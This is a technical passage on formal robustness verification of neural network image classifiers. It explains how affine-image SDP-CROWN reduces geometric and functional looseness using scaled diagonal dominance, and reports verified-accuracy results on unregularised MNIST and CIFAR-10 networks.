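The 53% figure is doubtful. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 paper by an overlapping team, uses the same network and radius and reports a PGD upper bound of 50.5%. If the images are also the same 200, PGD found counterexamples for at least five images that the low-rank method had declared robust. Numerical errors in the solver or a difference between the two set-ups could explain this. The gap between the full relaxation and SDP-CROWN would remain large even if the true figure were a few points lower.

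### Two sources of looseness

The 2026 paper extends SDP-CROWN to networks without Lipschitz regularisation. It attributes the weakness of earlier methods to geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the possible inputs to a layer in a larger, simpler set, and functional loss, which comes from choosing poor linear bounds over that set.

α-CROWN has no functional loss, because its lines are the best possible for a box, but the box itself can be much too large. SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss with a ball or, in a refined version, an ellipsoid whose axes run along the coordinates. Both shapes fit badly if a layer stretches its inputs in a slanted direction. Suppose a layer computes a₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and a₂ = (3x₁ − x₂)/2 from inputs in the unit ball. The possible values of (a₁, a₂) fill a tilted ellipse with semiaxes of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest ball around it has 2.6 times its area,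 and the ellipse that SDP-CROWN's formula gives has 1.6 times its area. (The layer is an illustration from the 2025 paper, but the sizes printed there do not match its weights.)

In general, the enclosing ellipsoid is too wide in its worst direction by a factor equal to the ratio of the layer's largest stretch to its smallest, measured after rescaling each neuron's input by the ellipsoid's semiaxes. This ratio can be very large in a trained network. The radius also gets multiplied by each layer's norm. The product of these norms is between 0.8 and 5.1 for the regularised networks, but between 325 and 1,132 for the five unregularised networks in the later study. With radii that large, the balls in the deeper layers put almost no constraint on the activations.

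Functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes CROWN computed for the box. Suppose the inputs to two neurons lie in a ball of radius 2 around (0, 1). The true maximum of the sum of their outputs is 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83. The inputs range from −2 to 2 and from −1 to 3, so CROWN's upper lines have slopes ½ and ¾ and give a bound of 4.30. Theorem 4.1 lowers the bound to 3.92 with the same slopes, and to the true maximum of 3.83 with both slopes set to zero. The new method therefore optimises the slopes together with its other variables.

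### Keeping the affine image

The derivation of Theorem 4.1 uses the ball only to limit the sum of the squared deviations (aⱼ − âⱼ)². If each neuron has its own weight λⱼ instead of a shared one, the same steps give

h = −½[S − Σ λⱼâⱼ² + Σ mⱼ²/λⱼ],

where S is any number that Σ λⱼ(aⱼ − âⱼ)² cannot exceed. With equal weights and a ball, S is λρ² and the formula is that of Theorem 4.1.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN gets a better S by remembering how the layer computes a. If a = Wx + b and x lies in an ellipsoid with semiaxes d around x̂, then x − x̂ = Du, where D is the diagonal matrix of the semiaxes and u has length at most 1. Writing Λ for the diagonal matrix of the weights λⱼ, the sum is

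Σ λⱼ(aⱼ − âⱼ)² = uᵀMu, with M = DWᵀΛWD.

The best S is therefore the largest eigenvalue of M, which is the smallest S for which SI − M is positive semidefinite. For the first layer, this describes the possible values of a exactly, because they are the image of the input ball under a linear map. Errors from earlier sets carry over to later layers, but applying the weights adds no new error.

The full theorem also includes each neuron's range and the old ellipsoid, both with non-negative multipliers. One choice of multipliers removes M's contribution and recovers the original SDP-CROWN bound, so with the best multipliers the new bound is never looser than the original.

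### What diagonal dominance gives away

M has a row for every input to the layer, and it changes whenever the weights λⱼ change. Enforcing the semidefinite condition exactly would require solving a dense semidefinite program at every step. The Lanczos method would avoid that, but its estimates err in the direction that can make the bound invalid. CROWN also requires a separate bound for each neuron's range, so it would have to process thousands of matrices.

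The 2026 paper instead uses row sums. By Gershgorin's theorem, no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest value of

Mᵢᵢ + Σ |Mᵢⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the other entries in row i. Rescaling the rows and columns by positive numbers l gives a family of such limits,

Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|,

each of them valid. If S is at least this large in every row, S times the identity minus M is called scaled diagonally dominant, and it must be positive semidefinite.

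Consider a single neuron with input 2x₁ + x₂, weight λ = 1 and inputs x in the unit ball around zero. Then

```
M =   4   2
      2   1
```

and the largest eigenvalue is 5, which is the largest value that (2x₁ + x₂)² can take. With l = (1, 1), the row sums are 6 and 3, so S is 6 and the offset is worse by ½. With l = (2, 1), both rows give exactly 5 and nothing is lost.

The best scaling is exact for every 2 × 2 matrix. It gives the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in which every off-diagonal entry has become positive, and for two rows the sign of that entry does not affect the eigenvalues. From three rows on, it can. Three neurons that receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, each with weight 1, give

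```
M =   2  -1  -1
     -1   2  -1
     -1  -1   2
```

The largest eigenvalue is 3, but the absolute values in every row sum to 4, and no scaling brings the largest row sum below 4. Taking absolute values removes the partial cancellation from the negative entries.

In a fully connected layer, the row sums can be much larger than the largest eigenvalue. If 100 neurons have 784 inputs each, with random weights of +1 or −1 and equal λⱼ, the largest eigenvalue is about 1,400 but the row sums are about 6,300. The method could then fall back on the ellipsoid. Row sums work better for convolutional layers, where two pixels have a non-zero entry in M only if some filter window covers both. For a 4 × 4 filter on a colour image, a row has at most 147 non-zero entries out of 3,072. The GPU code saves memory by computing only those entries. The large ones tend to lie on or near the diagonal.

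### Results without Lipschitz regularisation

The five unregularised networks are all convolutional. Three come from a study of linear relaxations and had ordinary or adversarial training. The other two, CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv-4, come from the SDP-FO experiments. Nothing in their training favoured this verifier. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, with the average time per image in brackets. The results for the original SDP-CROWN are from a stronger version that also uses each neuron's range. The branch-and-bound methods had a limit of 150 seconds per problem.

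| Network and ℓ2 radius | PGD limit | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 98 | 3 (2 s) | 30.5 (112 s) | 42 (8 s) | 69 (10 s) | 86.5 (27 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 (2 s) | 3.5 (147 s) | 33 (8 s) | 90.5 (4 s) | 96.5 (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 (2 s) | 25 (104 s) | 34.5 (7 s) | 51.5 (21 s) | 61.5 (40 s) |
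| CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 (3 s) | 13.5 (123 s) | 9 (8 s) | 39.5 (25 s) | 49 (49 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4, 32/255 | 53 | 0.5 (3 s) | 13.5 (116 s) | 14.5 (7 s) | 37.5 (21 s) | 42 (43 s) |

The plain Lipschitz bound verifies no images on any of these networks. On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN verifies 9% of the images, fewer than BICCOS, while the affine-image version verifies 39.5% without search. Adding branch and bound raises this to 49% and leaves 14.5% undecided. The search computes M's contribution once for the whole image and reuses it in every case it examines, which keeps the search fast.

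The two networks with ordinary training are the most relevant to verification-agnostic networks, because the only such classifier SDP-FO was tested on was small and fully connected. On both networks, most images withstand PGD at these radii, and the new method with search proves robustness for at least four fifths of those images. But the radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 8/255 lets an attacker change a single colour value by eight steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

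An ablation compared the average bounds on 20 images, each with all nine wrong classes, over a range of radii. On the unregularised networks, optimising the slopes gave tighter bounds than the original SDP-CROWN, adding the affine image with l fixed at 1 tightened them further, and optimising l gave the tightest bounds. The advantage over the original grew with the radius. On the regularised networks, the variants of the new method gave almost the same bounds because the propagated ball was already nearly tight.

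On unregularised networks, the method used the affine image only in the first layer, where it is exact. The large improvements therefore come from describing one layer better, and it is unclear how much using the image in deeper layers would add. On regularised networks, the gains over the original were smaller, from 2 to 11.5 percentage points without search. ConvLarge reached 66.5% in 8 seconds per image, or 70.5% in 14 seconds with branch and bound. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

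These figures cannot be compared with the ℓ∞ results on the same networks, because the two sets of allowed images are very different. SDP-FO's published figure for CNN-A-Adv at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.5% here. But that ℓ∞ ball extends over three times as far from the clean image in ℓ2 distance, while the ℓ2 ball lets a single colour value change by 32 steps instead of two. A certificate for this ℓ2 ball covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only about 0.6/255, and a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 2/255.
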